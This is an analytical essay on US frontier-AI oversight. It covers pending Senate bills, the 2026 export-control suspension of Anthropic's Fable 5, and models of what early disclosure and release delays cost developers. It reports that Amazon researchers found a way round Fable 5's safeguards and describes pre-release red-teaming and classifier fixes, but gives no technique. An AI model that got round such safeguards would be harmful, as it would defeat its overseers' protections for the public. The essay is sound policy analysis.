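Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan reported that the draft would also override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles in October, which included a role for federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role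 in AI safety framework*, 2026).

None of these bills is likely to pass in its current form. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that haven't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will control the next Congress, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects them to struggle because Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees some bipartisan openings but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

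### Mistakes, delay and favouritism

Testing mistakes do more harm when officials can block a release. Suppose officials review 200 models, 10 of which are dangerous. If their tests catch 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of the safe ones, they will block 28 models, 19 of them safe. They will also clear one dangerous model, which will reach the public with a stronger official endorsement than any voluntary test could give. These numbers are invented, but whenever dangerous models are rare, even a good test will produce many false alarms.

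The tests may also become less reliable. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee and their behaviour harder to explain. This is a reason not to leave the judgement to companies, but also a reason to doubt a regulator's verdict.

One way to limit false alarms is to set a high threshold, as the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both do. Baker Botts pointed out that none of the recent incidents disclosed by leading laboratories had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The threshold could still be met, because the draft requires only a foreseeable risk of such harm. But officials would have to argue from laboratory tests that a disaster was near, which is difficult before anyone outside has used the model. A power limited to imminent risk is therefore more likely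 to be used to withdraw a model already in use than to stop a release.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, would object to the delay. Gottheimer's bill would allow reviews of up to 60 days, and Sacks thinks America leads China by six to nine months. The deadline protects developers from a slow agency, but if the NSA had too few testers to meet it, models could be released unreviewed, and the public might not know which ones.

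Favouritism is probably the hardest objection to answer while the same administration is buying models from these companies and fighting one of them in court. The FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to give written reasons and apply any relevant methods the department has published. But the secretary, a political appointee, would have the final say, even over the department's own AI security chief. Anthropic's June framework offers stronger protections, such as equal standards for models with equal capabilities, quick judicial review, and a requirement that the agency go to court before imposing a remedy. Because going to court takes time, the framework also suggests allowing provisional orders for imminent dangers. These orders would expire unless a judge upheld them.

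### Open and foreign models

American law can block a release by an American company, but not one by a Chinese laboratory that posts weights on a foreign website. If a foreign developer matches a blocked model within six to nine months and publishes it, the block delays the danger by at most that long. The delay might still be worthwhile because people could use it to repair software, as Claude Mythos Preview's early users did with their head start. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, cited in Lehane's post, has called the period before such capabilities spread a "defenders window".

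The case for acting before release is strongest for open models made in America, because their release can't be undone. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer and people working with it, but probably not an unconnected person who already had a copy of the model. Lehane nevertheless warned against turning safety rules into "open-weights policy by another name". He argued that most open models compete on cost and control and are not at the frontier. A capability threshold would not cover those models, but it would give no reason to exempt an open model that reached the frontier.

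Congress has few ways to deal with foreign models directly. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices, which would protect federal systems but wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one. Anthropic's framework therefore pairs its rules for developers with spending on defences that would help whichever country a model came from, such as screening orders for synthetic genes and hardening widely used software.

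### Independent assessors and published criteria

The June order includes no power to block a release, but critics want to fix how it identifies covered models. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal by Mingyan Liu, argues that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. If the NSA's benchmark is flawed, no outsider with the right expertise can notice.

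Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research and development centers as assessors. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu compares this arrangement to FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services, and accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money.

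NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would also publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. The order contains no such criteria, so a hospital network or bank can't tell whether it qualifies or challenge a decision to leave it out. Published criteria would make it harder for officials to reward friendly companies. According to IAPP, civil society groups asked the government in September to publish the terms of its reviews, and publishing the criteria would partly meet that demand.

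The assessors would be more independent of developers than of the government. Liu counts their existing relationships with the agencies behind the benchmark as an advantage, but a center that relies on the Defense Department for contracts may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its test is wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose and pay their assessors, which creates the opposite problem. Anthropic's framework suggests a way to avoid both problems, in which an industry-wide fund pays evaluators and an agency assigns them at random in high-stakes cases.

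## The suspension of Fable 5 after officials had tested it

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used existing export control law against both models, forcing Fable 5 off the market. According to Anthropic, the US government had helped test Fable 5 before its release, but this did not prevent the suspension.

### From testing to shutdown

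Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 was Anthropic's first Mythos-class model for general use, with safeguards meant to stop everyday programmers from using it to hack infrastructure. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

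In the weeks before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic gave only the combined figure, so the officials' share of those hours could be small.

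It is unclear whether officials approved the launch or merely let it happen, and both accounts below come from Anthropic's side. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government the planned date several times and heard no objection. In *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, a person close to the company said Anthropic had received the government's approval.

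Some officials already wanted to intervene before Fable 5 came out, and the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace part of the distrust to a list of customers. Anthropic had given officials the names of 111 organisations, many overseas, that were to get Mythos, and the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. According to the Post, one was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

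On 11 June Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reported that at least five other companies contacted the administration that evening or the next morning.

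Accounts of what happened on 12 June conflict. One official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

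### An export licence for using a model

In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before providing either model to any foreign destination or any "foreign person" anywhere, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company failed to comply, but did not order a shutdown.

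Export lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, can use such a letter to tell a single company confidentially that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The requirement takes effect immediately. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two legal provisions that Lutnick cited. One is a regulation on exports that could serve military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The other is a part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power before.

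The rule on nationality comes from the idea of a "deemed export". Under American law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. A French engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa would therefore need to be covered by a licence, while a colleague with permanent residence would not. An online service can estimate where its users are, but as ISACA points out, it can't separate them by citizenship without identifying each one. Anthropic had no reliable way to do that immediately, so it shut out all users, including Americans.

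The rule also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein noted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that this might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The letter's wording also covered the British officials who had helped test the model.

Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the authority to do any of this. A model's weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but they stay on servers while customers send questions and receive answers. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and it explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The government could respond that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on huge numbers of its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay disputes this argument because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software,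 even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

Rozenshtein thought Commerce's authority was at least plausible. The rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answers if they help someone build software for cyberattacks. But most of Fable 5's answers don't help anyone do that. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests many lawmakers doubted that existing law covered it. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the directive in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

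Unlike the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered ten days earlier, the letter applied after release, carried a threat of prosecution, and used no published threshold. Officials had not yet designed the framework, so Anthropic could not have gone through its review. The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing did not cover export law. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* accused the administration of bypassing its own order to use "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

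Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, confirmed part of that criticism at a House hearing. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal sign-off.

### How dangerous was the finding?

The government gave more than one reason for acting. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, but he didn't explain what they would use them for. David Sacks, by then an informal adviser, publicly concentrated on Amazon's finding. In a post that Rozenshtein quoted, he described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Sacks, as summarised by Tom's Hardware (2026), the administration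 asked Dario Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Amodei declined.

A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). In the official's view, the company could have avoided the controls by taking the warning seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything and that the first call had contained only a demand to pull the model, without details. If both are telling the truth, officials may have mistaken a request for evidence for a refusal.

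Anthropic called the finding narrow. Its first statement described a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June, after the company had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several identified the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same exploit demonstration.

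If those results are right, the material in Amazon's report gave foreign intelligence services nothing they couldn't get from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and covered only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Someone using the same method for longer might have got more. Anthropic maintains that the method exposed no ability unique to Mythos, while FOX Business reported that it gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. These claims can't both be true, and the disagreement matters more than whether the individual flaws were minor.

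Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at the company's invitation and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

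CAISI's opinion should carry more weight, since Kessler told Congress that it was the part of the department that assesses frontier models. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's summary is fair, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that the department had just treated as inadequate, though even strong safeguards can have a vulnerability.

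Anthropic's complaint about the process is easier to assess than its claim about the finding. The company had asked for a statutory power with a fair procedure, but it got a letter with no technical explanation. On 18 June, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence, the legal basis and the criteria for restoring access. They also asked whether the department had judged competing models by the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act five weeks later.

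### The terms of return

Talks began at once and seemed to have stalled by 16 June. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many specialists think no developer can build. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei took a hands-off role to reduce friction and that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick instead.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a partial return. A second letter removed the licence requirement for releasing Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic had chosen the first users of Mythos Preview itself, but for a few days in June Lutnick decided which organisations could have its successor, Mythos 5.

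Commerce lifted the controls on both models on the evening of 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day. According to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), Lutnick announced that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is striking because the government had disclaimed preclearance four weeks earlier.

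A third letter from Lutnick set out three commitments. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic added its own promises in its post the same day.

| What Anthropic agreed to do | Where it appears | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Look for security risks and deal with them | Lutnick's letter | Commerce may require licences again |
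| Work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Lutnick's letter | Commerce may require licences again |
| Report malicious activity to the government | Lutnick's letter | Commerce may require licences again |
| Give officials expanded early access to important models and their safeguards, with staff to help | Anthropic's post | No stated penalty |
| Notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the repairs | Anthropic's post | No stated penalty |
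| Show officials its threat intelligence reports before publication | Anthropic's post | No stated penalty |
| Provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research | Anthropic's post | No stated penalty |

The first three are stronger than a public promise, because Commerce can readily impose a penalty, but they are vaguer than a law. The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that their terms are undisclosed. Lutnick also set no criteria for bringing the controls back and offered Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. The promise of early access covers models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, which is broader than the June order's cyber threshold.

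Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but interrupts more harmless programming work. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale might have shortened the argument in June, but it would also favour Anthropic's side, because a jailbreak scores low on the first criterion if weaker models can reproduce its results.

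### What the suspension cost

Customers who had no part in the dispute lost a product overnight. Some were using it to defend their networks, and CEPA argued that a measure aimed at attackers had hurt defenders. Many business contracts also did not provide for an 18-day suspension. Spencer Fane observed that the suspension was longer than the brief outages that service credits usually cover and shorter than the failures that let a customer cancel.

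Foreign customers learned that the US government could cut them off without warning. Some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI. According to Lawfare, the Japanese laboratory Sakana began advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Lawfare expected the loss of trust to outlast the ban.

The letter came soon after Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and it gave investors a new risk to consider. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blamed the suspension on a lack of proportionate remedies. Officials might, for instance, have given the company a week to install a better classifier while Fable 5 stayed online.

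### Did the preview make a difference?

Fable 5 was suspended three days after launch, even though Anthropic had let officials test its safeguards and had told them the release date. No known agreement promised that this early access would protect the model from later action. Testers can judge only the attacks they try, and a new finding from someone else can make their conclusions out of date within days.

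The pre-release testing may have helped Anthropic afterwards. CAISI could compare the old safeguards with the new ones, and the controls ended in under three weeks. Officials probably accepted the fix faster because they already knew the product, though there is no second case to compare.

There is little evidence that the directive was based on government testing. The finding came from Amazon's researchers, who were working on the released product. But Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He gave no dates for that evaluation. If it drew on tests from before the launch, early access did count against Anthropic.

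Anthropic seems to have been hurt more by what it told officials about its customers. It reported the extra 50 organisations itself, and according to the Washington Post the report damaged its trust with the agencies that soon asked for export controls. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage laboratories from being open with the government, according to Fortune (2026). Kessler, by contrast, said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June order. But BIS has used those tools against only one developer, which had shown officials its model.

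The preview made no legal difference, since Commerce could have sent the same letter about a model it had never seen. In practice, it affected how officials judged the company, because early contact had given them a standard of behaviour to hold it to. According to FOX Business, they faulted Anthropic's response partly because of the "expectations set before the Fable 5 rollout". Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for the new order. Anthropic then promised more early access as it got its models back.

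All of this comes from one case, and Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Sacks denied any connection, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth weakened that denial by celebrating the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, said he couldn't tell whether this was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Personality clashes may also have played a part. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, recommended an Axios account that blamed them for the shutdown.

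An administration official told Axios that no other model surpassed the level Mythos had set, a reason unrelated to Anthropic's identity. The official added that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. That sounds like a permission system, but the official was unnamed and the rule was unwritten. The rule also fits poorly with the treatment of GPT-5.5, which had matched Mythos Preview by early May and stayed on sale.

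Separating the effect of the preview from that of the feud would require a similar finding about a model from a developer on good terms with the White House. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the closest case. Officials restricted its first release too, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic isn't the whole explanation. But they did so by request and before launch, and OpenAI agreed while Fable 5 was still offline, having just seen what Commerce could do to a company that refused.

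## Why early disclosure could make a later delay costlier or cheaper

Anthropic told officials when it planned to release Fable 5, and OpenAI kept them informed about GPT-5.6. Early disclosure can make a delay more damaging to the developer, because officials who know the planned date will notice if the developer misses it. It can also make a delay less damaging, because a fault does less harm if testers find it in private than if customers find it in use.

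### What a developer loses by waiting

A developer that postpones a model loses some revenue and defers the rest. A customer who would have started paying in September may start in October, but if the customer signs a year's contract with a competitor in the meantime, the developer loses that year's revenue. When companies release six models in three months, as they did in early 2026, a new model may be the best available for only a few weeks, and a delay can take up most of that time. The lost revenue is about the same whether or not officials knew the planned release date in advance.

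A delay can harm a company's reputation only if people hear about it. Customers may decide that its release dates are unreliable, and investors may suspect that the model has a serious fault.

Political goodwill is officials' willingness to buy from a company, help it and believe its explanations. A delay can reduce goodwill if it wastes officials' time, but it can also increase goodwill if officials want the delay, as when the White House asked OpenAI to hold back the broad release of GPT-5.6.

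These losses are hard to separate in practice. Two drug companies, Corcept and Outlook, announced on 31 December 2025 that the FDA, the US drug regulator, had declined to approve their products. Corcept's shares fell 50% that day and Outlook's fell 61% in early trading on 2 January, according to BioSpace's *FDA Rejects Corcept and Outlook Filings, Crushing Stock Prices* (2026). Analysts at Truist Securities thought Corcept might need to run more trials, so investors were reacting to years of lower expected sales as well as to the embarrassment of rejection.

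### How telling officials changes those losses

Early disclosure can make a later delay more damaging for the developer, partly because more people know the planned release date. The TRAINS Taskforce, which helps CAISI test models, includes more than ten agencies, and trusted partners may also hear of a release. Any of them could leak the date or mention it to someone who does.

Officials and partners also make plans. Testers reserve computers and find colleagues with the right security clearances. A bank that expects early access to a model may assign engineers to repair the flaws it finds. If the model is three weeks late, those people have wasted time, and they may be less accommodating the next time the developer needs something.

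Outsiders who know that the government has been testing a model may also assume that a delay means the tests went badly. Companies postpone products for ordinary reasons too, such as a shortage of computing power or a billing system that isn't ready. The developer can deny that the tests went badly, but may be unable to prove it because the results are confidential. The suspicion should be weaker in an industry where harmless delays are common.

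Early disclosure can also make a later delay easier on the developer. If officials keep what they learn confidential, the developer can gain their expertise without its schedule becoming more widely known. It can also share responsibility for the delay by saying that it and the government wanted more time to test. That sounds better than admitting it wasn't ready, and it may satisfy a board that would otherwise ask why a competitor launched first. But a developer could use this explanation to cover up poor engineering while testers bound by confidentiality stayed silent.

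Finding faults before customers depend on the model probably saves the most, since a later repair may break their software. A fault that forces a withdrawal, as happened with Fable 5, costs far more than a repair.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to show officials a model. All the numbers here are invented to show how the effects combine. They are not estimates of any company's losses.

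Early disclosure adds an expected loss of q × Δv × R, where q is the chance that the developer will delay the model, Δv is the rise in the chance that a delay becomes public, and R is the reputational loss if it does. It also reduces the expected loss from a forced withdrawal by Δw × K, where Δw is the fall in the chance of a withdrawal and K is the loss a withdrawal would cause.

Suppose q is 0.5, Δv is 0.4 and R is $100 million. Disclosure then adds an expected cost of 0.5 × 0.4 × $100 million, or $20 million. If it also cuts the chance of a withdrawal by 3 percentage points, and a withdrawal would cost $2 billion, it saves an expected $60 million. The developer therefore gains $40 million on average by showing officials the model. If the other values stay the same, the cost and the saving are equal when R is $300 million.

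The result depends heavily on Δw, the amount by which disclosure lowers the chance of withdrawal, which is also the hardest number to estimate. With the other numbers unchanged, disclosure is worthwhile if Δw is more than one percentage point, but no developer could measure a change that small from a handful of releases. Officials forced Fable 5 off the market even though it had gone through government testing, so a cautious developer might set Δw at zero, in which case disclosure would have only downsides.

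The analysis so far has treated disclosure as affecting only whether people hear of a delay. Disclosure may also change q, the chance that a delay happens at all. Officials might find faults that the developer missed, which would make a delay more likely. Or they might find faults early enough for the developer to fix them and still release on schedule.

To include this in the example, suppose the chance that a delay becomes public is 0.2 without disclosure and 0.6 with it, which keeps Δv at 0.4. Suppose each delay also costs $150 million in lost revenue.

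| Chance of a delay after disclosure | Added reputational loss | Change in lost revenue | Total added cost | Net gain after the $60 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as before | $20 million | None | $20 million | $40 million |
| 70% | $32 million | $30 million more | $62 million | −$2 million |
| 30% | $8 million | $30 million less | −$22 million | $82 million |

A rise from 50% to 70% is just enough to cancel the gain. But that row of the table slightly understates the benefit of testing if the extra delays come from officials finding real faults, because they should then also prevent more withdrawals, and Δw should be larger than 0.03. It would stay at 0.03 if the extra delays came from false alarms or slow paperwork.

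Showing a model to officials early can make a later delay more expensive for the developer. Suppose a developer finds a fault shortly before launch. Without disclosure, a delay would cost it $150 million in revenue plus a 20% chance of $100 million in reputational damage, for an expected cost of $170 million. The expected cost rises to $210 million if officials have already seen the model. If a delay would remove the risk of a $2 billion withdrawal, a purely self-interested developer should delay when that risk is above 8.5% without disclosure, or above 10.5% with it. For a fault that carries a 9% or 10% risk, disclosure would therefore lead the developer to release the model instead of repairing it.

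That is the strongest reason to worry about early disclosure, but it assumes officials don't know about the fault. If they do, releasing the model anyway is riskier, because they are more likely to act against a company that ignored a known problem. In the example, if officials' knowledge raised the risk of withdrawal from 9% to 15%, the developer would again do better to wait. An early preview therefore discourages delay most when officials know the release date but haven't found the fault.

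The arithmetic also leaves out harm to other people, so a decision that is profitable for the company may still be a bad one. If a model helps criminals attack a hospital, much of the loss falls on the patients, and K includes that loss only if the developer has to pay for it.

### What political scientists know about backing down

The theory of audience costs is one way to think about R, the reputational loss. An audience cost is the penalty a person or organisation suffers for publicly backing away from a stated plan. Political scientists developed the idea to explain why governments sometimes believe each other's threats.

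Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models an international crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up. At each moment, two leaders choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down suffers a political penalty at home, which grows as the public confrontation continues. A leader who is bluffing therefore has reason to back down early, while the penalty is small, and one who stays in shows that he is probably serious. But if the confrontation lasts long enough, the penalty may become so large that both leaders would rather fight than back down.

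A developer could similarly make a delay harder for itself by mentioning a release month, then announcing a day, then taking orders. Each step makes the date more believable to customers and a postponement more embarrassing. Giving officials a date in confidence adds much less pressure than any of these steps.

Fearon assumed that audiences punish leaders who back down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested this assumption with experiments in public opinion surveys. In the main experiment, more than 1,000 American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the US president stayed out, and others that he threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so the main difference was the broken threat.

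Among people who read that the president had stayed out, 33% disapproved of how he handled the situation, compared with 49% of those who read about the empty threat. This 16-point gap is the audience cost. Tomz also found that a president lost more support the further he escalated before backing down.

This is good evidence that people dislike inconsistency when a survey shows it to them, but weaker evidence of how much the penalty matters. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz had not compared the penalty with the political damage from going to war. They ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war. A developer needs a similar comparison, because the embarrassment of a delay matters only relative to the embarrassment of releasing a faulty model.

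People may also care more about what a leader does than whether he said he would do it. In a survey experiment designed to separate the two, Chaudoin (2012) found that people with firm views on the policy reacted little to a broken commitment, while people without them reacted more. By analogy, customers who badly want a new model will resent a delay whatever the developer promised, and people who think AI companies are moving too fast will welcome one.

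Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, found that a president also lost support when he promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, though less than when he failed to carry out a threat. AI developers make both kinds of promise, to release a model and to hold one back. If a company has told officials it will hold a model back until it fixes a fault, releasing the model early would break the expectation it created.

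Evidence for audience costs is weaker in real crises than in surveys. Researchers who looked for them in crises since 1945 found hardly any, partly because leaders avoid making threats they can't back out of. AI developers can likewise avoid firm commitments by promising a model "in the coming weeks" or giving officials a range of dates.

### Does a private promise have an audience?

The people in Tomz's surveys knew about the president's threat, but a developer's promise to officials is usually confidential, so the public can't tell if the developer breaks it. On a strict reading of the theory, there is then no public audience cost.

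The audience for a promise can be small, but it must know about the promise, notice the breach and have some way to punish it. According to research on autocracies, members of the elite can punish a leader for backing down if they are able to coordinate, even when the leader has no voters to fear. Officials who receive a planned release date know about the promise and will notice a delay. CAISI's testers can't do much about it themselves, but their colleagues elsewhere in the Commerce Department control exports, and other agencies buy models.

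The dispute over Anthropic's list of Mythos customers suggests that such an audience exists. The public had no part in that arrangement, but some agencies reportedly lost trust in Anthropic because it later added customers to the list. Those agencies soon pressed for export controls.

That dispute, however, was about who would get a model. Officials have less reason to punish a developer for releasing one late. A delay gives testers more time, and if the developer has found a fault, officials will probably be glad that it waited. They are more likely to object to a surprise, such as learning the new date from a newspaper or finding that the developer has replaced the version they spent two weeks testing. A developer can avoid most of these objections by telling officials about changes promptly.

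Trusted partners may be less forgiving of a delay. A software company that has planned a product around a model loses money when the model is late, even if the delay is justified. It can complain publicly, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement, or switch to a competitor. If the developer chooses partners jointly with officials, as Executive Order 14409 proposes, an early government preview may also lead to early involvement by these partners.

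A confidential promise can also leak. If the original date becomes public after the developer has missed it, the public learns of the promise and the breach together, and the developer's reputation suffers over a commitment that never earned it any public credit.

### Deadlines in drug review

Drug regulation provides more data on delays than AI does, because the FDA has reviewed thousands of applications and recorded when it decided each one. Some research examines what happens when reviewers work to a deadline.

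In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and in return the agency accepted targets for how fast it reviewed drugs. By 2008 it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). No law required it to meet the deadline, but average review times still fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

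*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, 2008) studied the timing of drug approvals before and after the deadlines began, and found that the deadlines had concentrated decisions in the weeks just before they were due. It then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times.

| Later problem | Odds for drugs approved just before a deadline, relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
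|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because few drugs have such problems. The true ratio for withdrawals could plausibly be close to one or above twenty. FDA staff also disputed the study's data in a letter to the journal, so I would not rely on the exact figures.

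Even if the association is real, the deadlines may not have caused the safety problems. Reviewers under pressure might have missed warning signs, but difficult applications also take longer to review, so drugs with uncertain risks may have been more likely to reach the deadline. The earlier finding that decisions bunched before the deadline is easier to accept.

A release date can change behaviour even when no law enforces it. If a developer and officials agree on 30 days of testing before release, staff on both sides may treat the thirtieth day as the end of the work. A tester who notices something odd on day 28 then has to choose between asking for more time and leaving it out of the report. Early disclosure would therefore make a delay harder inside both organisations, even if no outsider knew the date.

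### What drug companies say after a refusal

Research on FDA drug rejections is also relevant to Δv, the rise in the chance that outsiders learn of a delay. When the FDA declines to approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter explaining why. For many years the agency generally kept these letters confidential, so a company could choose how much to tell the public.

Peter Lurie and colleagues (2015), then at the FDA, compared 61 of these letters, which the FDA sent between August 2008 and June 2013, with the companies' press releases. They divided each letter into separate statements about the application's faults and looked for matching statements in the release, as RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency* describes.

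Only 93 of the 687 statements in the FDA's letters, or 14%, had a match in the companies' press releases. The rate was about the same for statements on whether the drug worked (30 of 191) and whether it was safe (22 of 150). Companies issued no press release for 11 letters, and for another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. So for 24 of the 61 letters, readers could not have learned any of the FDA's reasons from a press release.

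Companies were much more open when the FDA wanted a new clinical trial. They made a matching statement for 19 (59%) of the 32 letters that called for one. But seven letters reported higher death rates among people who took the drug, and only one of the corresponding press releases mentioned this.

*Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) called the statistics "largely uninformative" because the researchers hadn't shown how many of the omitted reasons were material, meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision. This criticism weakens the 14% figure, since a letter can include many minor complaints, but it is much less persuasive about the omitted deaths. Karst and Torrente also suspected the FDA of campaigning for the power to publish its letters, though they conceded that the agency's frustration might be justified in some cases, because it had to keep quiet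 while companies described its decisions as arbitrary. CAISI would be in the same position if a developer blamed it unfairly for a delay.

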